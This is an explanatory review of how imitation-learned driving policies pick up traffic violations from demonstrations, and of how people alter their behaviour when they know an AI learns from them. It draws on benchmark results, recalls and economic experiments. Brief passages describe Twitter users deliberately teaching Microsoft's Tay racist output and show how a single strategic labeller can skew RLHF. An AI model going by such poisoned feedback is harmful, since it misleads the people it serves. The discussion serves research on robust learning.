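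## What driving policies learn from drivers who break the law

A policy trained on recorded traffic can learn the drivers' violations. It may also break the law because it copied lawful drivers badly or lacked information about the rule. Few experiments separate these causes.

### Violations on icy roads

In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) attribute one kind of violation directly to the demonstrations. They trained a vision-language-action model, which outputs throttle and steering based on a camera image and written instructions. The demonstrator was a scripted program driving in the CARLA simulator, so the study does not test the effect of human lawbreaking.

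The model first learned to imitate the program from about 20,000 images. Reinforcement learning then sampled four actions for each image, predicted where each would take the car, and checked the result against three rules based on the British Highway Code. An action's reward was its average rule score (1 for each rule kept and −1 for each rule broken, plus a small bonus) minus its squared distance from the demonstrator's action.

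The table shows how often the model complied on about 3,600 test images:

| Rule | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Safe speed, icy road | 43.6% | 100% |
| Safe speed, poor visibility | 98.4% | 100% |
| Safe following distance | 75–87% | 2–4 points higher |
| Giving way to pedestrians | 0% | 86–100% |

Dagda and colleagues attribute the icy-road result to demonstrations that did not always comply with the rules. This is plausible, because the program they describe reacts to red lights and obstacles ahead, and they don't mention it slowing down for ice. But they give no compliance rate for the program itself, and some of their other results point to a different cause.

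The model was a poor copy of the program. After imitation, its throttle was off by an average of 47% of the full range, while a model that always held the throttle halfway could never be off by more than 50%. An error that large could cause violations even if every demonstration were lawful. Reinforcement learning cut the throttle error to 19% in the best version, so the model became more like the demonstrator while breaking fewer rules. This could happen if the model moved away from the demonstrator only on icy roads, since the error is an average over all the images.

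The speed rule also seems to have been unnecessary for removing the speed violations. When Dagda and colleagues left it out of the reward, the model broke it 0.2% of the time, compared with 0.1% when they included it. Leaving it out raised failures to give way from 0% to 5.4%, nearly as much as leaving out the rule on giving way (6.1%). The rewards may therefore have taught the model to be cautious in general more than to follow three separate rules. The best version braked in 38.7% of straight driving, compared with about 30% for the other two, and accelerated in 4%, compared with about 10%. The test couldn't show whether this caution would keep the car from making progress, because it used recorded images rather than actual driving.

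Some of the roads labeled "icy" may have been wet instead, because the program drove in clear and rainy weather and a separate image model labeled the road surface.

Running the rule checker on the demonstrator program's actions would show how much of the problem came from the data. If the program kept a safe speed on 95% of icy roads, the model's 43.6% would mostly be its own error, but if the program did so on only 44%, the model would have learned the violations from the data.

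When the demonstrator breaks the law, the reward usually favors obeying it. If one rule applies, obeying it rather than breaking it adds 2.05 to the reward, while changing the throttle by its full range subtracts 1. If three rules apply, obeying one more adds only 0.68. The model would then get a higher reward by copying a violation if avoiding it meant changing the throttle by more than 83% of its range.

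### Breaking rules without learning from lawbreakers

*TrafficSignBench* (Smirnova, Zinkovich and colleagues, 2026) is a useful comparison because most of the planners it tested had never learned from demonstrations. The benchmark covers 34 traffic signs in simulated scenes built on real maps of Moscow. Each scene puts the planner where the sign matters. For example, the shortest route to the destination may run through a street with a no-entry sign.

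The main score is the share of runs in which the car both obeys the sign and reaches its destination. Eight standard planners, which had no explicit access to the rules, scored between 2.9% and 9.0%. Five were versions of a hand-written formula for following other cars, and two had learned by trial and error. Only PlanT-2 had learned by imitation, and its score of 5.9% was mid-range. A planner can therefore score this low without having copied anyone's violations.

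To train a better planner, Smirnova and colleagues gave PlanT-2 the signs as an input and produced a new set of demonstrations:

1. They added hard-coded rules to all eight planners, such as braking before a stop line.
2. They ran these planners on the training scenes and kept only the runs that reached the destination without breaking the target rule.
3. They kept up to two of the remaining runs per scene, favoring speed over comfort.
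4. They trained PlanT-2 to imitate them.

This is the kind of filtering described earlier, done by a program with the rule written into it. The retrained planner obeyed the sign in 96.6% of runs, but its main score was 72.3%, because in about a quarter of runs it obeyed the sign without reaching the destination. The original planner's main score was 5.9%. Main scores are the fair comparison, since a car that crashes before it reaches a forbidden turn also counts as obeying the sign, so compliance alone overstates how well the planner drove.

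The retrained planner did use the signs. In a smaller test on 580 scenes, hiding what each sign meant cut its compliance from 90.3% to 28.9%. But the original planner had neither the sign input nor the lawful demonstrations, so comparing the two planners doesn't show how much each change contributed. Giving a planner the sign input but training it on demonstrations that ignore the signs would separate the two effects. It would also directly test whether the planner learns violations from the demonstrations.

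### Penalizing planned routes

Demonstrations from a scripted driver can contain violations too. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *What Matters to Enhance Traffic Rule Compliance of Imitation Learning*, report that the program that supplied their demonstrations sometimes ran red lights and stop signs. They also identify a problem that would remain with perfect demonstrations. Their policy plans a short series of points for the car to drive through, and ordinary imitation penalizes only the distance between these points and the demonstrator's. Stopping a meter too late at a red light is therefore penalized no more than stopping a meter too early.

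Their remedy adds penalties for planned points that break a rule. At a red light, the penalty is

P = Σ cₜ · max(0, yₜ − y_line),

where yₜ is how far ahead point t lies, y_line is the distance to the stop line, and the weights cₜ add up to one. If two of four equally weighted points lie 2 and 4 meters beyond the line, the penalty is 1.5. Similar terms penalize passing a stop sign without almost stopping and taking corners too fast. Training multiplies each penalty by a fixed weight λ and adds it to the imitation loss.

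The table shows results on ten long simulated routes. The infraction score starts at 1 and shrinks with every violation or collision, and the driving score combines it with the share of the route completed:

| Version | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalties | 37.3 | 78.4% | 0.54 |
| Red-light weight 0.3 | 56.8 | 89.6% | 0.60 |
| Red-light weight 0.5 | 59.1 | 86.8% | 0.68 |
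| Red-light weight 0.7 | 54.4 | 84.4% | 0.64 |

The penalties helped, but two competing methods completed more of the route, at 89.1% and 91.6%. Zhou and colleagues found that weights that were too large disturbed driving in other situations, while ones that were too small did not make the policy obey. The infraction score combines collisions with traffic violations, so it doesn't show how many fewer red lights the policy ran.

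Judging by the formula, a weight of 0.5 can correct occasional violations but not common ones. Suppose a share p of the demonstrators run a particular light. Moving a planned point one meter back toward the line brings it closer to the drivers who stopped and farther from those who didn't, which adds 2p − 1 to the imitation loss. It also reduces the penalty term by λ · c, which is 0.125 when λ = 0.5 and four points are weighted equally. A policy that minimizes the total loss will therefore stop only if p is below about 56%. When p is below 50%, it would stop even without the penalty, because the imitation loss favors whatever most demonstrators do.

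If 80% of the demonstrators ran the light, as at the empty junction in the earlier example, λ would have to be above 2.4, but Zhou and colleagues saw the driving score fall at 0.7. In practice the penalty may help more than this calculation suggests, because a real network doesn't fit its data perfectly and the penalty also corrects its errors.

### Adding a reward for safety

Waymo, which operates self-driving taxis, has combined imitation with reinforcement learning on a much larger set of human driving. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of recordings from San Francisco. Their policy maximizes

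expected reward + λ · log π(a|s),

where the second term is averaged over the recorded human actions. Where the recordings cover a situation well, both terms guide the policy. In a situation unlike any recording, the reward does most of the work.

The reward penalizes the policy only for coming too close to other objects or to the edge of the road. Lu and colleagues explain that the policy learns to follow traffic rules by imitation, and they attribute a small number of failures to the lack of an explicit reward for following them. If human drivers roll through empty junctions, this reward does not discourage the policy from doing the same.

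They compared four methods, all trained on the most difficult tenth of the recordings. A failure is a collision or leaving the road, and progress is the distance traveled relative to the human driver:

| Method | Failures, hardest 1% of scenes | Failures, all scenes | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
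| Combined | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

The combined method was clearly safer in the hardest scenes but no better than the stronger imitation method overall. It also covered about 9 percentage points less of the human driver's distance. Adding a small reward for progress recovered some of that distance without much loss of safety. Running a red light counted as a failure only if it led to a collision, so the table shows little about how often the policies broke the law.

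*Learning Realistic Traffic Agents in Closed-loop* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2023) presents a related method called Reinforcing Traffic Rules. The policy is meant to match human driving as closely as it can without committing any infractions. Training replaces this constraint with a fixed-weight penalty added to the imitation loss. The policy learns from highway recordings and from invented emergencies, such as a car suddenly cutting in.

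The constraint reduced collisions in the emergencies from 12.1% to 3.6%, and in ordinary traffic from 0.89% to 0.38%. But it also increased the average distance between the simulated cars and the real ones after five seconds, from 4.50 to 5.16 meters. In kinds of emergency that were absent from training, collisions fell from 11.8% to 5.0%.

In the method's name, "infraction" means only a collision or leaving the road. Zhang and colleagues remark that the human drivers may already satisfy this constraint, in which case the constraint helps the policy learn without changing what it should learn. A constraint on speeding would change what the policy should learn, because many drivers speed and the policy would have to behave differently from them.

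Their policy controls the other cars in a simulator, where copying violations can be useful because a self-driving car trained only among law-abiding simulated drivers would be poorly prepared for real ones. Recordings that are good training data for predicting other drivers can therefore be bad training data for deciding how the self-driving car should drive.

Some violations come from planning too late rather than from bad examples. Huang, Mair and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning*, describe a car overtaking a long truck as it approaches a no-overtaking sign. A planner with a two-second horizon detects no violation until the car has no room to move back. They train a network to predict future compliance and use its prediction in the planner's choice of route. The network began to steer the car out of the left lane about 70 meters before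 the sign, compared with 50 meters for a planner without it. They present this as maps of preferred positions and report no violation rates, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

### Scoring a policy against the human driver

As in the stop-sign example, a test that rewards similarity to human driving can favor a policy that copies violations. Tests of driving policies often measure the distance between the policy's path and the recorded one. If a human drives at 33 mph in a 30 mph zone, a policy that keeps to the limit will be 6.7 meters behind after five seconds. That error is larger than the 5.16-meter average of Zhang and colleagues' method, even if the policy otherwise drives exactly as the human did.

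Simulations that replay recorded traffic can also penalize lawful driving through collisions, because the recorded cars can't react to the policy. Suppose the human drove at 36 mph in the same zone with another car one second behind. If the policy keeps to 30 mph, the replayed car will drive into it after six seconds. In a sample of failures from Lu and colleagues' tests, replayed cars hit a policy that had departed from the recording in 15 of the combined method's failures and six of the imitation method's. Lu and colleagues do not link these collisions to speeding, but any departure from the recording carries the same risk.

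Conventional driving scores don't solve the problem either. Among the standard planners Smirnova and colleagues tested, the one with the highest score had the lowest rate of obeying signs and reaching its destination.

NAVSIM, a widely used benchmark that tests planned routes on recorded scenes, checks several rules directly. Its second version includes checks for driving in the wrong direction and running red lights. For each filtered check m, the policy's score is

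1 if m(human) = 0, and m(policy) otherwise.

If the human driver failed a check in that scene, the policy passes it automatically.

The waiver is reasonable when the human driver had a good reason to break the rule or the recording is wrong. A driver may have to enter the oncoming lane to get around a parked truck, and a policy that does the same shouldn't lose points. Map and signal errors can also make lawful driving look illegal, as with the red lights in Waymo's data, and without a waiver a benchmark could penalize a policy for those errors.

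The objection is that the waiver also covers drivers who simply broke the law. Suppose the human runs a red light in 3 of 100 scenes. A policy that runs the same three lights and a policy that stops at all of them both get a full score for red lights. Unlike a distance measure, the waiver doesn't penalize the lawful policy, but it removes the scenes that could show whether the other policy had learned the violations. It also excuses more than the human's particular maneuver. If the human entered the oncoming lane to pass a truck, the policy could enter that lane in the same scene just to get ahead, without penalty.

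A benchmark could keep the waiver for its main score and report the excused scenes separately. Reviewers could then check which of those scenes contain a labeling error or a necessary maneuver, and score the policy on the rest without the waiver.

### Rolling stops and red lights in Tesla's cars

In the best-documented case of Tesla's cars rolling through stop signs on public roads, the company had programmed them to do it. In early 2022, Tesla recalled about 54,000 cars with a test version of its Full Self-Driving software. According to its recall report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, a "rolling stop" feature let the car pass through an all-way stop at up to 5.6 mph. The car did so only if it detected no relevant traffic, pedestrians or cyclists nearby, visibility was good, and every road into the junction had a speed limit of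 30 mph or less. Tesla disabled the feature with a software update.

These conditions closely match the earlier example of an empty junction where most drivers roll through. The designers may have had such drivers in mind, but the car was following an explicit instruction, not a habit learned from recordings. The recall is therefore evidence about what a regulator will accept, but not about whether driving policies learn violations from drivers.

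In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into whether Full Self-Driving breaks traffic laws. It covered about 2.9 million cars and followed 58 reports of violations, including running red lights and driving in the wrong direction. The investigation began as a preliminary evaluation, after which the agency either closes the case or examines it further.

Reports like these describe what a car did without establishing why. A car that runs a red light may have copied human drivers, misread the signal or followed the signal for another lane. The TrafficSignBench results show that a planner can break rules just because it lacks information about them, so a violation alone isn't evidence that the training data caused it.

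### The flow of traffic or the letter of the law

Designers with perfect control over what a policy learns would still have to decide whether it should obey laws that other drivers ignore. The usual argument for matching other drivers is safety. In 2014 Dmitri Dolgov, then the lead software engineer of Google's self-driving car project, told Reuters that driving more slowly than surrounding traffic could be dangerous. Google's car could therefore exceed the speed limit by up to 10 mph when other vehicles were speeding.

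Lu and colleagues give a simulated example of this danger. A policy trained without imitation slows down inside an intersection, and another car hits it from behind. But the other car was replaying recorded motion and couldn't react, so the example shows that unexpected slowness can be risky, but not how often a real driver would fail to brake.

The law sometimes supports this side of the argument. Huang and colleagues mention a German rule that drivers must not impede the flow of traffic, and they treat briefly exceeding the speed limit to avoid an obstacle as a reasonable deviation. They also rank their rules, so the car may break a less important rule to keep a more important one. Keeping a safe distance ranks first, above obeying a no-overtaking sign. Obeying the law can therefore require judgment, but this kind of ranking doesn't allow the car to break a rule merely because other drivers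 do.

One argument for following the letter of the law is that the flow of traffic is a poor standard. In the British speed counts, most cars kept to the limit on motorways but exceeded it on 20 mph roads, so a car that matched the typical driver would drive legally on a motorway but speed past homes and pedestrians in town. If automated cars became common and all matched each other, they would also help set the speed they were supposed to follow. A car that keeps to the limit can instead slow down the drivers behind it, which may be what the limit was meant to do.

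The safety argument also applies only when other vehicles are close enough for a difference in speed to matter. At an empty junction there is no traffic to match, so rolling through saves a few seconds without making anyone safer. Tesla's feature worked only when the car detected no relevant traffic nearby, which made it hard to defend with this argument.

A designer who accepts the safety argument can write the exception down, as Google did, and limit it to certain roads and speeds. A regulator can then examine the exception and order the company to remove it. If the policy learns the same behavior by imitation, the behavior has no stated limit, and the company can't disable it as easily as Tesla disabled the rolling stop.

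## Demonstrators who know that an AI is learning from them

People rarely know that a recording of their driving will train a machine, and those who do may drive differently. Suppose a driver hears that a self-driving car will copy what she does at a junction today. She may make a full stop because she wants the car to have better habits than her own. She may stop for three seconds, longer than she thinks necessary, to make the lesson clear. Or she may stop and wave everyone else through, because she will share the road with these cars and would gain if they gave way too readily. In all three cases, the recording shows her taking more care at the stop sign than usual, but only the first is simply better driving. In the second she exaggerates to teach, and in the third she distorts the data for her own gain.

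### Turning down money to train an AI

Most of the evidence comes from games played for money. In an ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects. If the responder rejects, neither player gets anything. A responder who cared only about money would accept any positive amount, yet people often reject offers below about 30% of the total. A responder who rejects an offer gives up money, so the rejection is evidence of a fairness norm.

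Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested whether people reject more offers when an AI is learning from them. In their first experiment, 213 people recruited online each responded to 24 proposals for splitting $10, half from an AI and half from another person. Offers ranged from $1 to $6, and the researchers counted those up to $3 as unfair. They told 110 participants that their responses would train an AI that they would face in a follow-up session. In every round, these participants saw a webcam icon and the words "Offer used to train AI" as a reminder. The other 103 were told nothing about training.

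The participants who were training an AI rejected more of the unfair offers than the control group did. The reported test statistic implies a difference of about 0.36 standard deviations, a measure of the typical spread between individuals. If acceptance rates followed a bell curve, a randomly chosen trainer would have rejected more than a randomly chosen control participant about 60% of the time.

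Rejecting unfair offers could have been an investment. Participants received 5% of their earnings from one random round, so rejecting all 12 unfair offers would have cost them only about 5 cents on average. The follow-up session paid 15%, so an AI that had learned to offer $2 more would have earned them an extra 30 cents.

The second experiment, with about 335 people, therefore added a group whose AI would face other participants instead of them. The table gives the differences from the control group, calculated from the reported tests. Positive numbers mean that the trainers rejected more:

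| Group | Unfair offers | Fair offers |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1, would face the AI | 0.36 | −0.08 |
| Experiment 2, would face the AI | 0.62 | 0.47 |
| Experiment 2, others would face it | 0.69 | 0.29 |

Whether participants would meet the AI themselves made no detectable difference, and the data rule out a gap of more than about 0.3 standard deviations on unfair offers. Personal gain in the follow-up session can't explain the behavior of people who trained an AI for others. They may still have hoped that somebody else would return the favor, as Treiman and colleagues suggest. But TRIADS, the Washington University institute that funded the work, describes very similar results in a further version where nobody would face the trained AI, which makes reciprocity a less likely explanation.

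In the second experiment, the extra rejections of fair offers were mainly rejections of $4. Trainers may have been exaggerating to teach, by rejecting offers they would normally have accepted in order to set a higher standard. But the first experiment found no such effect, so the evidence for this is weak.

Participants also had to guess what the AI would learn from them, because the researchers didn't explain how it worked. An AI that copies responders would learn to reject low offers, while one that tries to maximize its own earnings would learn to make the lowest offer that people accept. Participants might have acted differently if they had known which kind they were training.

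### Feeling watched, and acting the same way later

*The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five experiments on people who knew they were training an AI. Only the training groups saw a webcam icon, and being observed changes behavior. According to GovTech's *As We Train AI, Researchers Find It May Be Training Us*, one experiment removed the icon and the training group still gave up money to make the AI fairer, so the icon was not essential. But these participants still knew that their choices would be analyzed, so removing the icon reduced the feeling of being watched without eliminating it. A better comparison group would be told that psychologists were studying its choices, with no mention of an AI.

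Treiman and colleagues also invited people back two or three days later and told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. Those who had trained one in the first session kept playing the same way. The researchers conclude that the new behavior had become habitual.

A task that took about five minutes is weak evidence that people formed a habit. They may have remembered how they played and found it easier to do the same again than to rethink it. Alternatively, Kool suggests in WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* (2024) that the experiment may have brought out people's natural tendency to reject unfair offers, without their thinking much about the consequences for the AI. Thinking about consequences can also make people less likely to follow a rule. In the traffic-light experiments of Gächter and colleagues, people who first worked out what they would earn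 by breaking the rule followed it less often.

This persistence, whatever its cause, complicates comparisons of aware and unaware behavior. If a driver trains a car on Monday, her driving on Wednesday may no longer show what she would have done without the training session.

### When the algorithm decides for somebody else

The ultimatum-game experiments all come from the same research group. In *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) studied a related question with a different game and got a less encouraging result.

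The experiment used a dictator game, in which the recipient can't refuse the division. Each of 161 dictators, mostly students in Frankfurt, made 30 choices between two ways of dividing money with a partner. An algorithm then learned from these choices, predicted what the dictator would choose in a new case, and imposed the predicted division on the pair. The experiment tests whether people behave differently depending on whom the trained algorithm will affect. It doesn't test the effect of knowing about the training, because everyone knew beforehand how the procedure worked.

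The table shows how often dictators took the selfish option when it was better for them and worse for their partner:

| Whom the algorithm affected | Selfish choices |
|---|---|
| Only the current pair | 66% |
| Also a future pair | 68% |
| Also a future pair, with the dictator paid half of what the future dictator got | 73% |
| The same, but with a 50% chance of being paid half of what the future recipient got | 48% |
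| Only the current pair, but with a 50% chance of swapping payoffs | 58% |

Dictators did not become more generous when they learned that the algorithm would also decide for strangers. But with only 34 dictators in each of these two groups, the experiment could have missed a drop of up to about ten percentage points. The large change came when dictators might become recipients themselves.

Self-interest doesn't fully explain that change. Over all 30 choices, a dictator who cared only about their own earnings would have chosen selfishly 80% of the time when the swap affected the future payment, and 70% of the time when it affected only the current pair. The actual figures were 59% and 64%. So dictators were more generous when generosity earned them less, although this difference mostly lost statistical significance after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons. Klockmann and colleagues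 suggest that people considered the other side because they were uncertain about their own position, as in John Rawls's thought experiment, where people choose rules for a society without knowing their place in it.

This may not contradict the second ultimatum-game experiment, where people trained an AI fairly for strangers, because that experiment's control group didn't know about any training, while every dictator did. Knowing about the training may have made all the dictators somewhat fairer, and being told about a future pair may have had no further effect.

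A companion experiment by the same economists is closer to how companies collect data. Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) varied how much each person's choices affected the algorithm. When responsibility was shared among many contributors, people chose more selfishly, and the resulting algorithms favored selfish decisions. A driver who is one of 100,000 contributors may therefore skip the full stop she would make if the car were learning from her alone.

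### Demonstrations meant to teach

A person who is trying to teach chooses actions for what they reveal. Mark Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model this by assuming that a teacher chooses a trajectory τ with a probability that depends on what an observer would conclude from it:

P(τ | teaching R) ∝ P(R | τ)^α

Here R is the reward function the teacher wants to convey, P(R | τ) is the probability an observer would assign to R after watching the trajectory τ, and α measures how carefully the teacher selects trajectories. Someone who is only doing the task would instead choose trajectories with high reward.

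The experiments used a grid of colored tiles, some of them dangerous. People who knew that someone would learn from them took less direct routes that made clear which colors were safe. Even an ordinary IRL algorithm, built on the assumption that nobody is teaching, learned more from these demonstrations than from those of people who were just doing the task. A driver who wants to teach the stop rule would likewise choose a route past empty junctions, because stopping in front of a truck reveals almost nothing about the rule.

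*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Russell and colleagues (2016), treats demonstration and learning as a single game in which the human and the robot both try to maximize the human's reward, but only the human knows what it is. In one example, a person makes two items and a robot then makes many more. The person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Working alone, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot would then conclude that she wants staples and make 90 more, for a total value of 46.9. If she makes one of each instead, the robot infers that she is nearly indifferent and makes 50 of each, for a total of 51. She accepts slightly less value from her own items so that the robot will produce much more.

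The weak point for norm learning is the assumption that the human and the AI both pursue the human's reward. A driver who wants automated cars to roll through stop signs can teach them to do so very effectively. Cooperation ensures that the car learns what the driver wants, but the behavior it learns is still illegal.

The learner also has to know whether the person is teaching. Suppose drivers with and without the norm behave as follows at an empty junction:

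| Driver | Rolls through | Stops briefly | Stops for three seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 80% | 19% | 1% |
| Norm, driving as usual | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| Norm, teaching | 0% | 5% | 95% |

When an ordinary driver who holds the norm stops briefly, a learner that takes the stop literally counts it as evidence for the norm by 80 to 19, or about 4 to 1. A learner that expects a teacher counts the same stop as evidence against the norm by nearly 4 to 1, because a teacher would have stopped for longer. Mistaking a teacher for an ordinary driver is much less harmful. If a teacher stops for three seconds, a literal reading favors the norm by 20 to 1 when the correct figure is 95 to 1, so the learner reaches the right conclusion with too little confidence.

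Milli and Dragan (2019) argue in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* that a literal reading of demonstrations is more robust when the learner isn't sure whether the person is trying to teach. In their tests on human demonstrations, the literal reading worked better even when people were trying to teach, probably because real teachers don't follow the mathematical model of teaching closely. A learner should therefore be slow to read meaning into what a demonstrator didn't do.

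### Demonstrations meant to sway the machine

Some people train a machine to do what suits them. Treiman and colleagues cite Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from its conversations on Twitter in 2016. Users deliberately taught it to post racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. In a milder case, Treiman told GovTech that she quickly swipes past videos so that a recommendation algorithm will show her fewer like them. Her viewing history is then a poor measure of how much a video interested her, but it accurately reflects what she wants to see in the future.

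Research on strategic behavior usually assumes that people weigh the drawbacks of distorting their data against what they gain from the trained system. Suppose three drivers each demonstrate how fast automated cars should go on a certain street. Their preferred speeds are 20, 22 and 30 mph. If everyone is honest and the cars adopt the average demonstrated speed, the cars will travel at 24 mph. But the third driver can get her preferred speed by demonstrating 48 mph, which raises the average to 30.

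If the cars adopt the median instead, they will travel at 22 mph, and the third driver can't change that by driving faster. Driving below 22 mph could only move the median further from what she wants. The other two drivers can't gain by misrepresenting their wishes either. A learning rule with this property is called strategyproof.

Taking the median removes drivers' incentive to exaggerate but not their wish to speed, so if the speed limit is 20 mph, the honest median of 22 is still illegal. The method also depends on choosing a single number, but a driving policy involves many decisions, and someone may gain by giving way on one to get more on another.

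Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study the problem for AI systems that learn from several people's comparisons. They show that a single strategic person can cause existing methods to produce a badly misaligned policy. They also prove that, with k people, any fully strategyproof method can do k times worse than the best policy. Their method takes a cautious median of the reward functions it estimates for each person. It is only approximately strategyproof, but it approaches the best policy as the numbers of people and comparisons grow, if the data cover the relevant behavior well enough.

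People do not always exploit such an opportunity. *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2025) changed the ultimatum game so that responders trained an AI responder, which would later answer proposals from them or from other participants. Accepting unfair offers was now the profitable strategy, because it earned money immediately and taught the AI to accept low offers in the follow-up session, but participants still rejected them.

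Treiman and colleagues take this as a sign that people rely more on intuition than on deliberation when they train an AI. But someone who deliberated and cared about fairness would also have rejected the offers, so the choices alone don't show which one people relied on. In the dictator game, the most generous group took longer over its choices, averaging 13.9 seconds compared with 9.9 seconds for the most selfish group. That doesn't fit well with the idea that fairness is the quick response, although the games differ and the economists had not planned the timing comparison in advance.

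Both experiments suggest that distorting data for gain is less common than strategic models predict, at least for small sums. Dictators who could profit twice from a selfish algorithm were not significantly more selfish than those who couldn't. But Tay's users distorted its data without any financial incentive, and a haulage company with thousands of vans would have far more to gain than a student playing for a few euros.

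### Which behavior shows the norm?

Suppose drivers normally stop at 20% of empty junctions, but at 80% when they know a car is learning from them. A designer has to decide which rate to treat as evidence of the norm.

The argument for learning from behavior that people stage for an AI is that people show what they endorse when they set an example. A parent who crosses on red when alone may wait for green with a child, and most people would say that the child is learning the right rule. Much of drivers' everyday behavior at a junction comes from impatience, which few of them would want a car to learn. On this view, demonstrators who know that an AI is learning from them leave out some of the violations that filters and labels would otherwise have to catch.

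The argument for learning from everyday behavior is that people may demonstrate an ideal they wouldn't want to live with. A driver can easily stop at every sign for one recorded trip, but she may be less happy in a car that does so on mornings when she is late for work. Staged driving may also leave out the exceptions that make a rule workable. In St. Louis, Treiman's example, people often run short yellow lights. She told GovTech that careful demonstrators might produce a perfect driver, which could be more dangerous there, and that AI "might need to learn to run yellows".

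Her example mixes predicting other drivers with imitating them. A car in St. Louis has to allow for a driver behind who expects it to go through a yellow light, but it doesn't have to run every yellow light that other drivers would.

If people held machines to ideals they rejected for themselves, they should set higher standards when they won't have to live with the result. This didn't happen in either set of experiments. Responders were about equally strict whether they or others would face the AI. Dictators became more generous when they might be the recipients, and stayed selfish when only strangers were. But these people were choosing how a machine would treat others or might treat them. None of them had to give up a daily convenience because of what they had taught it. A direct test would let people train one system knowingly and another through their everyday behavior, then choose which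 should drive them to work.

In the stop sign example, the AI should learn from the staged behavior, because the written law is the intended norm. Choosing between staged and ordinary behavior is harder when the norm is unwritten. People on their best behavior may follow the official version of a rule, such as never interrupting in a meeting, even though everyone who works there accepts some interruptions. Klockmann and colleagues argue from their results that most people are not ideal ethical models, so designers should consider giving machines explicit ethical rules instead of simply aggregating what people do.

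### Recording people with and without their knowledge

A learner doesn't have to choose one kind of data. The difference between aware and unaware behavior is itself informative, because people are more likely to change what they think a machine should get right. An invented set of recordings might look like this:

| Behavior | Unaware | Aware |
|---|---|---|
| Stops fully at an empty junction | 20% | 80% |
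| Stops fully for cross traffic | 100% | 100% |
| Takes the road along the river | 60% | 61% |
| Brakes smoothly | 55% | 75% |

The jump at the empty junction suggests a norm that drivers recognize but often break. The route along the river looks like a preference or a habit, since nobody changes it for the machine. The stops for cross traffic remain uninformative because they can't become more common. Drivers may brake more smoothly out of courtesy to passengers or to show off their skill, and we can't tell which from the difference alone.

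In the earlier formula, the log-odds of rolling at the empty junction are b(c − w). They fall from 1.39 to −1.39 when drivers become aware. If b is 1 and the cost of stopping, c, stays the same, awareness has the same effect as adding 2.77 to the norm weight, w. This figure combines the effects of better behavior, teaching and any attempt to gain.

Separating these requires more than two groups of drivers. One group could know nothing about the recording, another could know that traffic researchers will watch it, and a third could know that it will train a car. Comparing the first two groups would measure the effect of an audience, and comparing the last two would measure what training adds. Researchers could also vary whether the drivers will later share the road with the trained car, as in the ultimatum-game experiments. If only the drivers who will share the road change their behavior,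 personal gain is a likely reason. Treiman and colleagues found that changes in behavior persisted, so each driver should either belong to just one group or provide the unaware recordings first.

Recording people without their knowledge raises a problem of consent, because asking for their consent would tell them about the recording. In the ultimatum-game experiments, the control group agreed to take part in a study without being told about AI training. Withholding that information is easier to justify for a harmless game than for months of someone's driving. Klockmann and colleagues told everyone about the algorithm and cited the European Union's proposed rule that people should know when they are interacting with an AI system. Such a rule may offer little protection against recordings that later become training data, since a driver who passes a roadside camera isn't obviously interacting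 with an AI system.

Asking for permission afterward respects people's wishes but can bias the data. At the empty junction, 10 drivers stopped and 40 rolled through. If one of those who stopped and half of those who rolled through ask the researchers to delete their recordings, 9 stops and 20 rolls remain. The stopping rate in the data then rises from 20% to 31%, which overstates how often drivers normally stop. The researchers could correct for this if they were allowed to keep a count of deleted stops and rolls, though some drivers might object to that too.

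Drivers could instead consent to a year of recording, from which the researchers will use a few randomly chosen days without saying which. They may become less aware of the camera as the months pass. The diffusion of responsibility that Klockmann and colleagues observed might even help, because people who think that any single choice hardly matters may behave more as they usually do. But the researchers can't be sure that a driver has forgotten the camera, and a year of recordings contains far more about a person's life than whether they stop at stop signs.
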